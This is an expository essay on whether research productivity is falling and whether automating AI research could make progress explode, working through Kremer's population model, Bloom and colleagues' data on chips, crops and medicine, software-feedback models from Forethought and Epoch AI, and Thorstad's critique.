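Ben Garfinkel examined Kremer's claim in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, which set off a long argument. Critics of the claim who prefer radiocarbon evidence see a few jumps in population separated by long stagnation. China's population, for example, seems to have stagnated for thousands of years after farming began. A commenter on Garfinkel's post replied that the feedback can be explosive even if the growth rate rises less than proportionally with size. The commenter estimated that since 10,000 BC the growth rate of world output has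 risen with output to the power of about 0.55, which would still lead to a singularity if it continued.

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth, which seems fair. Growth clearly became much faster over human history, but it is less clear that the acceleration was smooth or that larger populations were the main cause.

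### How falling birth rates broke the loop

The feedback worked only while better technology led to more people. Kremer's fuller model drops the assumption that population adjusts immediately. Families can grow only so fast, so as technology improves faster, population growth falls behind and people get richer. At low incomes, getting richer raises population growth because fewer people die young. At higher incomes, birth rates fall, for reasons that Kremer says include the rising value of parents' time, higher wages for women and longer education.

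World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since declined. An essay from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy describes this as a reversal, because women in most of the world now have fewer children even as material standards rise. In the condition above, q has fallen to zero or below, so progress no longer creates more potential researchers. Many countries now have birth rates that would eventually shrink their populations.

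If Kremer is right, human researchers produced faster-than-exponential growth for thousands of years, which weakens the general claim that such growth needs machines. It depends on whether progress increases research effort enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition of this kind for AI, in which progress increases research effort through automation, now that it no longer does so through birth rates.

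Even with an unbroken loop between population and technology, people could not have produced the kind of explosion that AI forecasters have in mind. A new researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train, and by Ord's theorem, growth cannot become singular unless the generation time can shrink towards zero. Kremer's simple model has a singularity because it lets population adjust instantly. At its fastest, world population doubled in about 35 years, which is growth of about 2% a year. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, even permanent population growth at that rate would support technological growth of only 0.65% a year.

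### Raising the limit without AI

The most promising way to speed up progress with human researchers is to use talent that the world currently wastes. The United States, Western Europe and Japan together have about a billion people, and China and India each have at least as many. Jones can imagine the number of researchers rising three- to sevenfold as poorer countries develop. With a return of one third, this would eventually raise the level of technology by 44% to 91%. If half of the effect arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth over that century.

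Women are another large group whose talent is underused. They made up less than 3% of US inventors in 1976 and less than 12% in 2016. Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to US growth over the next century. Children who never meet an inventor are less likely to become one, even with equally good maths scores, so talent is also going unused among poor families in rich countries.

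These gains would be large by the standards of economic policy, since together they could offset much of the slowdown that Jones expects. But they would raise the level of technology, not its long-run growth rate. If everyone on Earth became a researcher as productive as today's, the research workforce would be 700 times larger, but technology would rise only about ninefold in the long run. Growth of 2% a year would produce the same increase in 110 years.

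Longer education has a similar limit. If each year of study makes a researcher 5% more productive, twenty years of study gives every generation of researchers the same advantage over people without it. For education alone to sustain exponential growth, people would have to learn in proportion to what earlier generations knew. A child whose parents had twice as much knowledge and skill would have to learn twice as much in every hour of school. Jones finds essentially no evidence for this, and lifespans limit how long anyone can study.

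Enhancing human cognition could produce a one-time gain in technology or make progress accelerate. A single treatment that doubled every researcher's output would have the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, a 26% gain in the level of technology if the return is one third. But if better technology kept producing better enhancements, as in Vinge's Intelligence Amplification, research effort would again increase with progress, and people would still be doing the research. Progress would accelerate under the same condition as in Kremer's model. With a fixed number of researchers, λ at 1 and β at 3.1, each 1% improvement in technology would have to keep making every researcher more than 3.1% more productive. In a field with a smaller β, a smaller productivity gain would be enough.

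## What do data on research productivity show?

How far human researchers can take a technology depends heavily on β, and Jones's figure of about 3 for the US economy comes from historical data on research productivity. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known collection of these data, covering computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the US economy as a whole. It tests the assumption, made in many growth models, that a constant number of researchers can produce constant exponential growth. In almost every case, research effort rose steeply while growth held steady or slowed, so research productivity fell.

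### Measuring effort and output

Bloom and colleagues measured output differently in each field, usually as the percentage growth in a measure of progress such as the number of transistors on a chip or bushels of corn per acre. Effort was harder to measure because company records include research spending more often than the number of researchers. To estimate it, they divided research spending by the average income of US men with a college degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. If a company's research budget rises from $100 million to $300 million while a graduate's income rises from $50,000 to $100,000, its effort rises only from 2,000 to 3,000 researchers.

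Adjusting research spending only for ordinary inflation would overstate the growth in research effort. Salaries rise as technology improves across the economy, so a team of the same size costs more each year even after inflation. Counting that extra cost as extra research would make research productivity appear to fall even if it was constant.

The method counts money spent on laboratory equipment as if it had been spent on hiring people. It also gives less able researchers less weight if they earn less. The main calculations set λ to 1, which leaves out crowding. Bloom and colleagues repeated them with λ at 0.75 and still found large declines in research productivity. They add that even halving the growth of research effort would not change the conclusion.

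### Computer chips and the whole economy

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a growth rate of 35% a year with continuous compounding. Bloom and colleagues treat this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014 and find that the research effort behind it rose by a factor of 18 over that period.

An 18-fold increase in research effort over 43 years is a growth rate of ln(18)/43, or about 6.7% a year (Bloom and colleagues give 6.8%, presumably from an unrounded factor). Since output kept growing at a constant rate, research productivity must have fallen by 6.8% a year, halving every 0.693/0.068 ≈ 10 years.

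The factor of 18 depends on which research is counted. The data cover 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment around the world, many of which also worked on other things. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but 8% in 2010. Research effort rose by a factor of 8 to 26, depending on how Bloom and colleagues adjust for this. Counting Intel alone would give a factor of 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so most of that increase is one company's growth. If transistor growth has slowed in recent years, research productivity has fallen more steeply than they estimate.

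For the whole economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research output by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic output that more labour and capital cannot explain. That growth rate fell by nearly half between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year, halving every 13 to 14 years.

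Economists wanted both single-product and economy-wide data because each covers a gap in the other. Research might get harder within every product while new products keep arriving to replace the exhausted ones, as electric power followed steam. Studies of single products would miss this, but the economy-wide measure of research productivity includes growth from new products and still falls. That measure could mislead if a larger economy spreads its researchers over more products, because the number working on each one may not have risen at all. Data on chips and corn reduce that concern by showing that research effort rose within single products too. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that research on inventing new products might be as productive as ever if all the extra effort went into improving old ones. They think this unlikely, since a growing economy would have good reason to expand the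 productive kind of research.

### Why β is small for chips

With λ at 1, research productivity is proportional to A^(−β). Its annual rate of decline is therefore β times the growth rate of A, which gives

β = rate of decline in research productivity / growth rate of technology

For chips, the annual decline in research productivity divided by the annual growth of technology is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues divided roughly 5.1% by 1.5% in their 2017 working paper and got 3.4. The published figure is 3.1, which the same decline would give if technology grew by 1.65% a year. This difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

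Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy, even though β is about fifteen times smaller for chips, because chips improved much faster. Transistor counts doubled more than 21 times in 43 years, and each doubling made further proportional progress only about 15% harder (2^0.2 is 1.15). The economy's technology doubled only about one and a half times in seven decades, but each doubling made further proportional progress more than eight times harder (2^3.1 is 8.6). If chips had improved at 1.5% a year, the same β would have reduced their research productivity by only 0.3% a year.

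Companies were willing to keep adding researchers because so many industries wanted better chips. Bloom and colleagues contrast chips with products such as aircraft, whose speed may have improved slowly because β is large.

But β depends on the units of A, so comparisons between fields are inexact. The number of transistors that fit on a chip rises with the square of how finely a factory can draw lines on it. If A measured that fineness instead of the transistor count, which would be equally correct, A would grow by 17.5% a year and β would be about 0.4. Doubling the transistor count is also very different from doubling the whole economy's productivity, so β alone can't show which field's researchers face the harder problems.

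### Crops and firms

Bloom and colleagues compared yields per acre for four US crops with research spending from 1969 to 2009. One measure of research effort covered only work on better seeds, and the other also included work on protecting crops from weeds and pests.

| Crop | Rise in effort, seeds only | Research productivity, per year | β | Rise in effort, with crop protection | Research productivity, per year | β |
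|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23.0× | −9.9% | 7.2 | 5.3× | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Soybeans | 23.4× | −7.3% | 6.3 | 7.3× | −4.4% | 3.8 |
| Cotton | 10.6× | −3.4% | 2.5 | 1.7× | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| Wheat | 6.1× | −6.1% | 6.8 | 2.0× | −3.3% | 3.7 |

Yields grew by around 1.5% a year on average. When only seed research counts as effort, research productivity fell for all four crops. The size of the decline is much less certain. Also counting crop protection research lowers β for corn from 7.2 to 4.5 and turns the decline in research productivity for cotton into a rise.

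One objection is that farmers may have moved onto poorer land, which would hold down average yields even as seeds improved. Bloom and colleagues reply that the area planted with some of the crops has shrunk, according to Bui's (2025) slides on the published paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Land quality would also have had to fall at an implausible and accelerating rate.

The data on firms cover a wider range of industries but measure ideas much less directly. Bloom and colleagues studied publicly traded US companies that reported research spending, and measured output by growth in sales, stock market value, employment or sales per worker. Averaged over all the samples, research productivity fell by about 9% a year, or by a factor of roughly 15 over three decades. The results varied widely, and research productivity rose in about 12% of the 469 firms with three decades of sales data.

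A company can gain sales by taking customers from a rival, without any new idea. Young companies also tend to grow fast and slow down as they age, which would look like falling research productivity in this data. The main sample leaves out decades in which a firm shrank, but a version that kept them, with growth set to a minimum of 1%, still showed research productivity falling eightfold over three decades. The published paper added US census data on manufacturers, which showed that the wage adjustment did not create the decline. Bui reports that research productivity in that data fell by 7.8% a year when the economists divided spending by wages, and by 6.0% a year when they counted scientists directly.

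In 2020, Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund repeated the firm-level analysis for Germany and China and found that research productivity was falling in both countries, as in the United States. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, reviews the original study alongside evidence from other papers and finds that further improvement keeps taking more research in a variety of fields.

### Medicine and drug discovery

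Life expectancy in the United States has risen in a roughly straight line since 1950, by about 1.8 years per decade, so percentage growth would be a poor measure of medical progress. Bloom and colleagues instead measured progress against a disease by estimating the years of life saved each year as its death rate fell. They measured research effort by counting scientific publications about the disease or, alternatively, only those reporting clinical trials.

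For cancer as a whole, research productivity fell by 0.6% a year between 1975 and 2006 if research effort is measured by all publications, and by 5.1% a year if it is measured by trials. For breast cancer, the declines over the same period were 6.8% and 10.1%. For heart disease, between 1968 and 2011, they were 3.7% and 7.2%. These large gaps suggest that publications are a crude measure of effort. Researchers may have split their work into more papers.

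Cancer research also became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive after that. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial fell from more than eight to just over one. A single β cannot describe a field that gets easier and then harder, and a new field could still be getting easier.

In drug discovery, the decline in research productivity is called Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Some of the explanations it gives have little to do with scientific difficulty. For example, new drugs have to improve on old ones that are now cheap, and regulators have become more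 cautious.

Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern after adjusting for wages. Research productivity in new drugs fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, halving about every 11 years. It then more than doubled by 2014, to about a fifth of its 1970 level. *Breaking Eroom's Law*, a 2020 paper co-written by Scannell, also dates the end of the long decline to around 2010.

A recovery after decades of decline is hard to explain with a fixed β, because the stock of existing drugs kept growing throughout. Better tools or a change in what companies choose to work on can evidently outweigh increasing difficulty for a while. But a cure for a common disease and a minor alternative to an existing drug each add one to the count, so it doesn't measure how much medicine improved.

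### Is exponential growth the right yardstick?

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that improves a technology by a fixed percentage. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, questions this benchmark. According to an OECD chapter on technological progress, many researchers do not adopt it.

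Whether chip research became more or less productive depends on how productivity is measured. The number of transistors per chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the number added each year rose by about as much. Research effort rose 18-fold, so the average researcher in 2014 added about 165,000 times as many transistors per chip as one in 1971.

In the economy as a whole, however, the absolute gain per researcher fell to about a fourteenth of its former level between the 1930s and the 2000s. Technology roughly tripled while its percentage growth fell by nearly half, so the absolute gain each year rose by about 70%, but research effort rose 23-fold. The gain per researcher also fell for corn, since yields only about doubled. Switching to absolute gains therefore removes the decline for chips, but not for crops or the economy. Some economists go further and argue that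 productivity growth is additive.

The percentage measure of research productivity is usually the relevant one for an intelligence explosion, because the question is whether the growth rate can rise. Chip researchers added more and more transistors without raising the growth rate.

### Hidden quality and less able researchers

Official statistics may miss some of the benefits of new technology, such as better quality or free online services. If they do, research has been more productive than it looks. The published reply, as Bui summarises it, is that research effort doubled every 10 to 15 years, so the true growth rate would have had to double as often to keep research productivity constant. With effort up 23-fold, an economy whose technology grew by 1.5% a year in the 1930s would have needed growth of about 35% a year in the 2000s. If statistics missed one percentage point of growth every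 year, the trend would barely change.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024) raise a more serious challenge in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*. They argue that much of the decline in research productivity comes from the expansion of research. The people with the greatest aptitude tend to enter the profession first. As the profession takes in a larger share of the workforce, it has to draw in people who are less suited to it, so average aptitude falls.

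The wage adjustment should already give less weight to less able researchers, but it may not fully correct for differences in ability. Employers in a rapidly growing profession may also have to pay more for the same ability. Dividing their research budget by the income of an average graduate would then overstate how much research ability they hired.

In the latest version of their paper, Ekerdt and Wu use US data for 1960 to 2021 to estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by half, and that the decline in productivity after adjusting for ability is half what earlier studies reported. They were still refining the work in 2026. Bloom and colleagues found that economy-wide research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. Adjusting for a halving of ability would leave a fourfold fall, which is a third smaller on a logarithmic scale. If the same fraction applied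 to the whole period, β would drop from 3.1 to about 2.1, and 1% annual growth in the number of researchers would support technological growth of about 0.5% a year instead of 0.3%.

Ekerdt and Wu point out that this part of the decline is also temporary, because it depends on research taking up a growing share of the workforce, which can't continue forever. Once that share stops growing, the average ability of researchers would stop falling for this reason, although problems might continue to get harder. Their argument lowers the estimate of β substantially, but not to near zero.

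### Do ideas still turn into growth?

All the economy-wide estimates assume that slower growth per researcher means fewer or smaller ideas per researcher. Fort and colleagues (2025), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, split the process into two steps, from researchers to ideas and from ideas to growth. They used patents to measure ideas, linked the patents to US firms over 46 years, and found that patents per researcher had risen. Firms that patented more still grew more. The weakness was in the part of firms' growth unrelated to patents.

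If that is right, economic growth is a poor measure of research output. Companies might invent as much as ever while weak competition, slow adoption or an ageing workforce holds back growth. An economist who attributed all of the slow growth to falling research productivity would overestimate β.

However, patents vary in how much progress they represent. Patents per researcher can rise because companies protect smaller inventions or because the law has made patents easier to get. Fort and colleagues also look at high-quality patents, but quality is hard to judge. Their result is compatible with Bloom's if each researcher produces more inventions but each invention improves the technology by a smaller percentage.

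Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that a growing body of evidence contradicts the pessimistic interpretation, under which, it says, progress could in the extreme case end. The dispute matters for policy because an economy needs more or better researchers if finding ideas is the problem, but much of the extra research could go to waste if the problem is turning ideas into growth.

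The dispute matters much less for chips and crops. Progress there is measured physically, in transistor counts and crop yields, so weak competition between companies can't make it look slower than it was. Research productivity still fell in both fields. The case that technical progress gets harder is therefore stronger for particular technologies than for the whole economy, even though Jones's growth forecasts depend on the economy-wide β.

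Institutional changes could also explain falling research productivity. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may have shifted towards "defensive" research, which protects their market position but adds little to technology. Bui mentions heavier regulation and a shift from basic to applied research. These problems would not necessarily get worse as technology advanced, whereas β measures how much harder research becomes as technology advances.

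Historical data make it hard to tell whether research productivity fell because chip technology advanced or because of unrelated changes over time, such as institutional decay, since technology improved over the same years. A decline of 6.8% a year could come from either or both. The cause matters for any forecast of much faster progress. If research gets harder as technology advances, compressing 40 years of chip progress into four would also compress 40 years of increasing difficulty. If the cause is institutional decay, productivity would decline for only four years. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, warns that poor data, wrongly specified models and close correlation between inputs and outputs can make such estimates highly uncertain or unreliable.

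### The common pattern

The table collects the main results. For medicine it uses the count of clinical trials, and for corn the count of seed research only.

| Field | Output | Growth in effort, per year | Research productivity, per year | Halving time (years) | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | Exponential growth of about 1.5%, slowing | 4.3% | −5.1% | 13–14 | 3.1 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Exponential growth of 35% | 6.8% | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
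| Corn, 1969–2009 | Roughly exponential growth, slowing | 7.8% | −9.9% | 7 | 7.2 |
| Firms' sales, three decades | Growth, slowing | 6.7% | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | Little trend in yearly approvals | 6.0% | −3.5% | 20 | not applicable |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | No clear trend in years of life saved annually | 7.1% | −7.2% | 10 | not applicable |

As research effort grew exponentially, output grew exponentially at best, and medicine produced only a fairly steady flow of improvements. Chips best fit the model in which research becomes increasingly difficult, because effort and output both grew at a steady rate for four decades, as Jones's formula g = λn/β predicts. The formula fits the economy less well because economic growth slowed while research effort kept rising.

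When output grows steadily, this kind of data can reveal r, the return to research, but not λ and β separately. For chips, r is 35/6.8, or about 5. That is equally consistent with λ = 1 and β = 0.2 and with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. Doubling the number of researchers overnight would double the pace of progress in the first case, but raise it by only 41% in the second.

A sudden increase in research effort would go well beyond the historical record. In the fields in the table, effort grew 4% to 8% a year, so laboratories had a decade or so to absorb each doubling. Bloom and colleagues suggest that duplication of work would be worse if research effort doubled within one year.

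The productivity figures for each field also reflect help from other fields. Chip designers, for example, benefited from better software and new materials, which raised their measured productivity. Davidson and colleagues model these links as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. If one field suddenly advanced ten times faster while the others kept their usual pace, it would receive less outside help for each step forward, and its research could get harder more quickly than the historical β implies.

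All of the data come from research done by humans. Some causes of the decline in research productivity would probably not affect machines, since the millionth copy of a program is as able as the first and does not need longer schooling as knowledge accumulates. Others might, because machines would still have to find improvements that earlier researchers had missed. Economists can sensibly measure human research effort in units of a graduate's salary, but for machines they would have to count computing power or running copies, and would need separate data on what each of those can discover.

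## If machines did all the research, would progress explode?

Full automation leads to self-sustaining acceleration only if better AI adds to research effort faster than the remaining discoveries get harder. In the ideas production function, this means r, the return to research, has to be above 1. Most central estimates for software are above 1, but the uncertainty is large and some of the adjustments are guesswork.

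### The software feedback loop

In the simplest version of the loop, a company has a fixed stock of computers running programs that can do every research task. When the software improves, each program needs less computing power for the same work, so the same computers can run more programs.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model of this loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One machine researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last even though the workforce keeps doubling, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

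Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more papers than the one before. Two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and every doubling after that takes three quarters as long as the one before. In the model, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. If each doubling instead took twice as many papers as the one before, progress would be exactly exponential, because the workforce doubles too.

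The same result follows from the ideas production function. Let K be the computing power, which stays fixed. The number of machine researchers is proportional to A·K, so with suitable units L = A·K, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = (A·K)^λ · A^(1−β) = K^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = K^λ · A^(λ−β)

With K fixed, g rises with A only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

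The table shows three cases, all with λ at 0.6 and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

| β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% longer | 17 years | 64 years | never |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | 11 years | 15 years |
| 0.2 | 3 | 24% shorter | 3.9 years | 4.1 years | 4.1 years |

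When β is 0.5, for example, the doublings take 12 months, 11.2 months, 10.4 months and so on. Together they take 12 / (1 − 0.933) = 179 months, or about 15 years. If r were exactly 1, a thousandfold gain would take 10 years and a millionfold gain would take 20 years.

Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ. With λ at 1 and β at 0.83, r is still 1.2, but the singularity arrives after about nine years instead of 15.

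All of these times are proportional to how long the first doubling takes. If that doubling took one month, the two singularities would arrive after about 15 and four months, and even the case that slows down would reach a thousandfold gain in under a year and a half. Eth and Davidson estimated in early 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. Their rough estimate for just after full automation is a doubling every month or two.

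They expect this initial jump because training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. The computers that trained a frontier system of early 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, a number they expected to reach many millions within a few years. But the first systems able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would initially do only as much as a few thousand experts.

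The equation leaves out the time it takes to train each new system. Eth and Davidson think training time would probably delay an explosion, not prevent it, because better algorithms can also shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could cut each training run to a third of its length and still train a system with ten times as much effective computing power. Each generation would improve less than if the company had kept its runs the same length.

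### Estimates from chess engines and other software

Researchers can estimate r before machines do any research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, did this for five areas of software in *Estimating Idea Production*.

The best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. The estimate measures efficiency by how much less computing power newer versions need to play equally well, and counts a gain of about 99 points on the Elo scale of playing strength as one doubling. It measures research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day on the project's shared testing platform. The 255 data points gave a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which makes r about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. An r below 1 suggests a fizzle,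 but this one is not significantly different from 1. It also measures the return to testing, which depends on computing power as well as people.

Dividing the 55% growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency by the 23% growth rate of research effort, as was done for chips, gives about 2.4, nearly three times the full model's estimate. This simpler method works best when both have grown steadily, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

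For each of the other four areas, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress, which isn't enough to fit the equation in the usual way. They started with possible values for r from 0.03 to 38 and used that one rate to narrow the range. They measured research effort by the number of people who published papers on the subject.

| Area | Period | Efficiency doubled every | r, central estimate | r, 90% range | r by simple division |
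|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.5 |
| Learning by trial and error | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | 1.7 |
| Logic problem solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | 4.2 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | 1.5 |

Efficiency in the second row refers to how much practice a system needs, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints. All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for logic problem solvers excludes values below 1. The data for those solvers are also some of the weakest. The estimate that their efficiency doubles every two years combines the usual two-year doubling of Moore's law with another paper's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

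The estimate of r also depends heavily on who counts as a researcher. The number of people working on leading chess engines, for example, can grow much faster than the number working on all game-playing programs, because it starts from a smaller base. For the same progress, faster growth in effort gives a lower r. Effort can also rise because a field already looks promising, in which case part of the correlation between effort and progress doesn't come from research causing progress.

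It can even be hard to show that research effort has any effect on progress. Erdil and colleagues found statistically significant evidence of an effect for Stockfish, but not for the US economy using data from Bloom and colleagues. In the US data, research effort and technology rose so closely together that 66 yearly observations provided about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent ones. These data add little support for the belief that more research brings more progress, though people may have good reasons to hold it.

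### From software in general to AI

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of these areas to frontier AI, so they treat its r of 1.4 as an important starting point and adjust it upwards. Techniques applied after the main training, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it tools, multiply the gains from better training, and including them might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency measures mostly miss, might double it again. After these adjustments, their best guess for r is between 1 and 4.

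The most important weakness of the historical estimates is that computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, who used it to run more and larger experiments. An estimate that counts only people attributes all of the resulting progress to the researchers.

Suppose, for example, that software improves by 60% a year while the number of researchers grows by 40% and computing power for experiments by 100%, all continuously compounded. Counting only researchers as the input gives an r of 60/40, or 1.5, which is enough for an explosion. But if researchers and computing power contribute equally, their combined input grows by 70% a year, and the return to that input is 60/70, or 0.86, which is not enough.

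With a fixed stock of computers, the loop's effective return would reach the full 0.86 only if better software reduced the compute needed for experiments as quickly as it reduced the compute needed to run machine researchers. If experiments still needed as much compute as before, only half of the research input would grow with the software, and the effective return would be 0.43. Progress would slow down in both cases, even though r appears to be 1.5.

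Eth and Davidson point out that better software often reduces the computing power that experiments need. Machines might also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. But each increase in computing power may have made a new set of easy discoveries possible, and this would stop if hardware stayed fixed. Eth and Davidson make a judgement about how far to lower their range for r, and move it from almost entirely above 1 to between 0.5 and 2.

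A later estimate is also uncertain about whether r is above or below 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, according to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). If λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes one year, an r of 0.4 makes each doubling take nearly twice as long as the last, while an r of 3.6 leads to a singularity in under four years.

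Critics also dispute the assumption that L = A·K. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a 2025 paper by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, a commenter argued that twice as many copies of an AI system would not do twice as much research. Identical copies lack the variety of ideas and training that human colleagues bring, so they share the same blind spots.

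Davidson's co-author replied that the copies would work on different problems and could retrain, as human engineers do. A company that keeps hiring people also has to accept less able candidates, but it could copy its best AI researcher as often as it liked. The commenter accepted this for a few copies but still expected diminishing returns in a company staffed entirely by one mind.

Neither side offered a measurement. If research effort rises as (A·K)^γ, progress accelerates only if γ·r is above 1. With r at 1.2, γ would have to be above about 0.83. With r at 3, a γ of 0.34 would be enough.

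The commenter also noticed that the draft quoted an r of 1.51 for linear programming, where the full model gives 1.08. The co-author had meant to use simple division throughout because he thought it less likely to go wrong from a poor choice of model. But for Stockfish, simple division predicts an explosion where the full model predicts a probable fizzle, which is a reason to be careful with the simpler method.

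### Adding chips and robots

AI could also design better computer chips, and robots could build more of them. Forethought estimates how likely each feedback loop is to keep progress accelerating once machines have taken over the work, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

| Feedback loop | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Chance when combined with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|
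| Better software | 50% | 50% |
| Better chip technology | 65% | 75% |
| More chip production | 80% | 90% |

For chip technology, Forethought starts from a historical r of about 5. That figure covers all inputs to chip research, including equipment, so Forethought reduces it to 3 by assuming that human thought makes up 60% of them. It then doubles this to 6, because better chips allow a company to train more capable AI researchers as well as run more of them. Finally, it lowers the estimate to about 4 because easy discoveries run out, and lower still because many experts think the current kind of chip is approaching its physical limits. The result is still comfortably above 1, but it depends on several rough adjustments.

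The argument for chip production relies less on new discoveries. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, chips and robots, so r for production is about 1 even if technology doesn't improve. Any improvement in the robots raises r above 1. Scarce raw materials could push it below 1, although Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

Combining the loops makes acceleration more likely because their r values add up. Suppose research effort depends on software multiplied by chip performance. If 1% more effort eventually improves software by 0.5% and chips by 0.7%, effort then rises by about another 1.2%. That is more than the initial 1%, so progress accelerates, though it would slow down with either loop alone.

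Forethought calls this work a rough research note, and its percentages are judgements. The three loops can also fail for a shared reason. For example, all three would be weaker if greater intelligence added little to research. Adding chips and robots makes acceleration more likely but lengthens the generation time.

### How fast and how large?

Davidson and Houlden modelled a software explosion and ran the model repeatedly with different values for four main quantities: the initial speed-up from automation, r, the progress lost when researchers duplicate each other's work, and the distance to the limits of software.

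They estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that the figure would be more than ten years. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including the gains from growing computing power.

The 60% can exceed Forethought's 50% for sustained acceleration because the initial jump alone may be enough to compress several years of progress into one. With λ at 0.6, a hundredfold increase in research effort immediately speeds up progress about 16-fold. If β is 0.75, progress then slows, but software would have to improve a hundred-million-fold before progress fell back to its old pace, and it would probably reach some other limit first. Progress like this could be as hard to keep up with as self-sustaining acceleration.

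Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a millionfold software improvement could mean. A company might start with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast. It might end with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a human and much more capable than any expert.

Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its exact numbers. They estimated the distance to the limits of software mainly from interviews in which people guessed how far efficiency could exceed the human brain's. In an online discussion, one of them agreed that a critic could fairly use a much wider range and give more weight to very dramatic explosions. More uncertainty about r would also give more weight to a fizzle.

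### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth it requires. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, defines that hypothesis as the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond that of an average human. He gives five reasons for doubt:

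- Such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
- Every technology eventually meets physical limits.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in his 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published version. The milder word is more accurate, because r could be 0.5 or 2.

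Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. He accepts that machines may cope better than people with a large body of existing knowledge. But the easy fish are gone no matter who is fishing, so research productivity should fall for machines too. He argues that even a small decline would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

This is a good argument for a positive β, but a positive β doesn't rule out acceleration, because research effort also compounds over many rounds. In the table's case with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, further proportional progress is 32 times as hard after ten doublings. But there are 1,024 times as many machine researchers, and after allowing for crowding they contribute 64 times as much, so the growth rate has doubled. With β at 0.75, progress would be 181 times as hard, and the same workforce would produce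 only about a third of the original growth rate.

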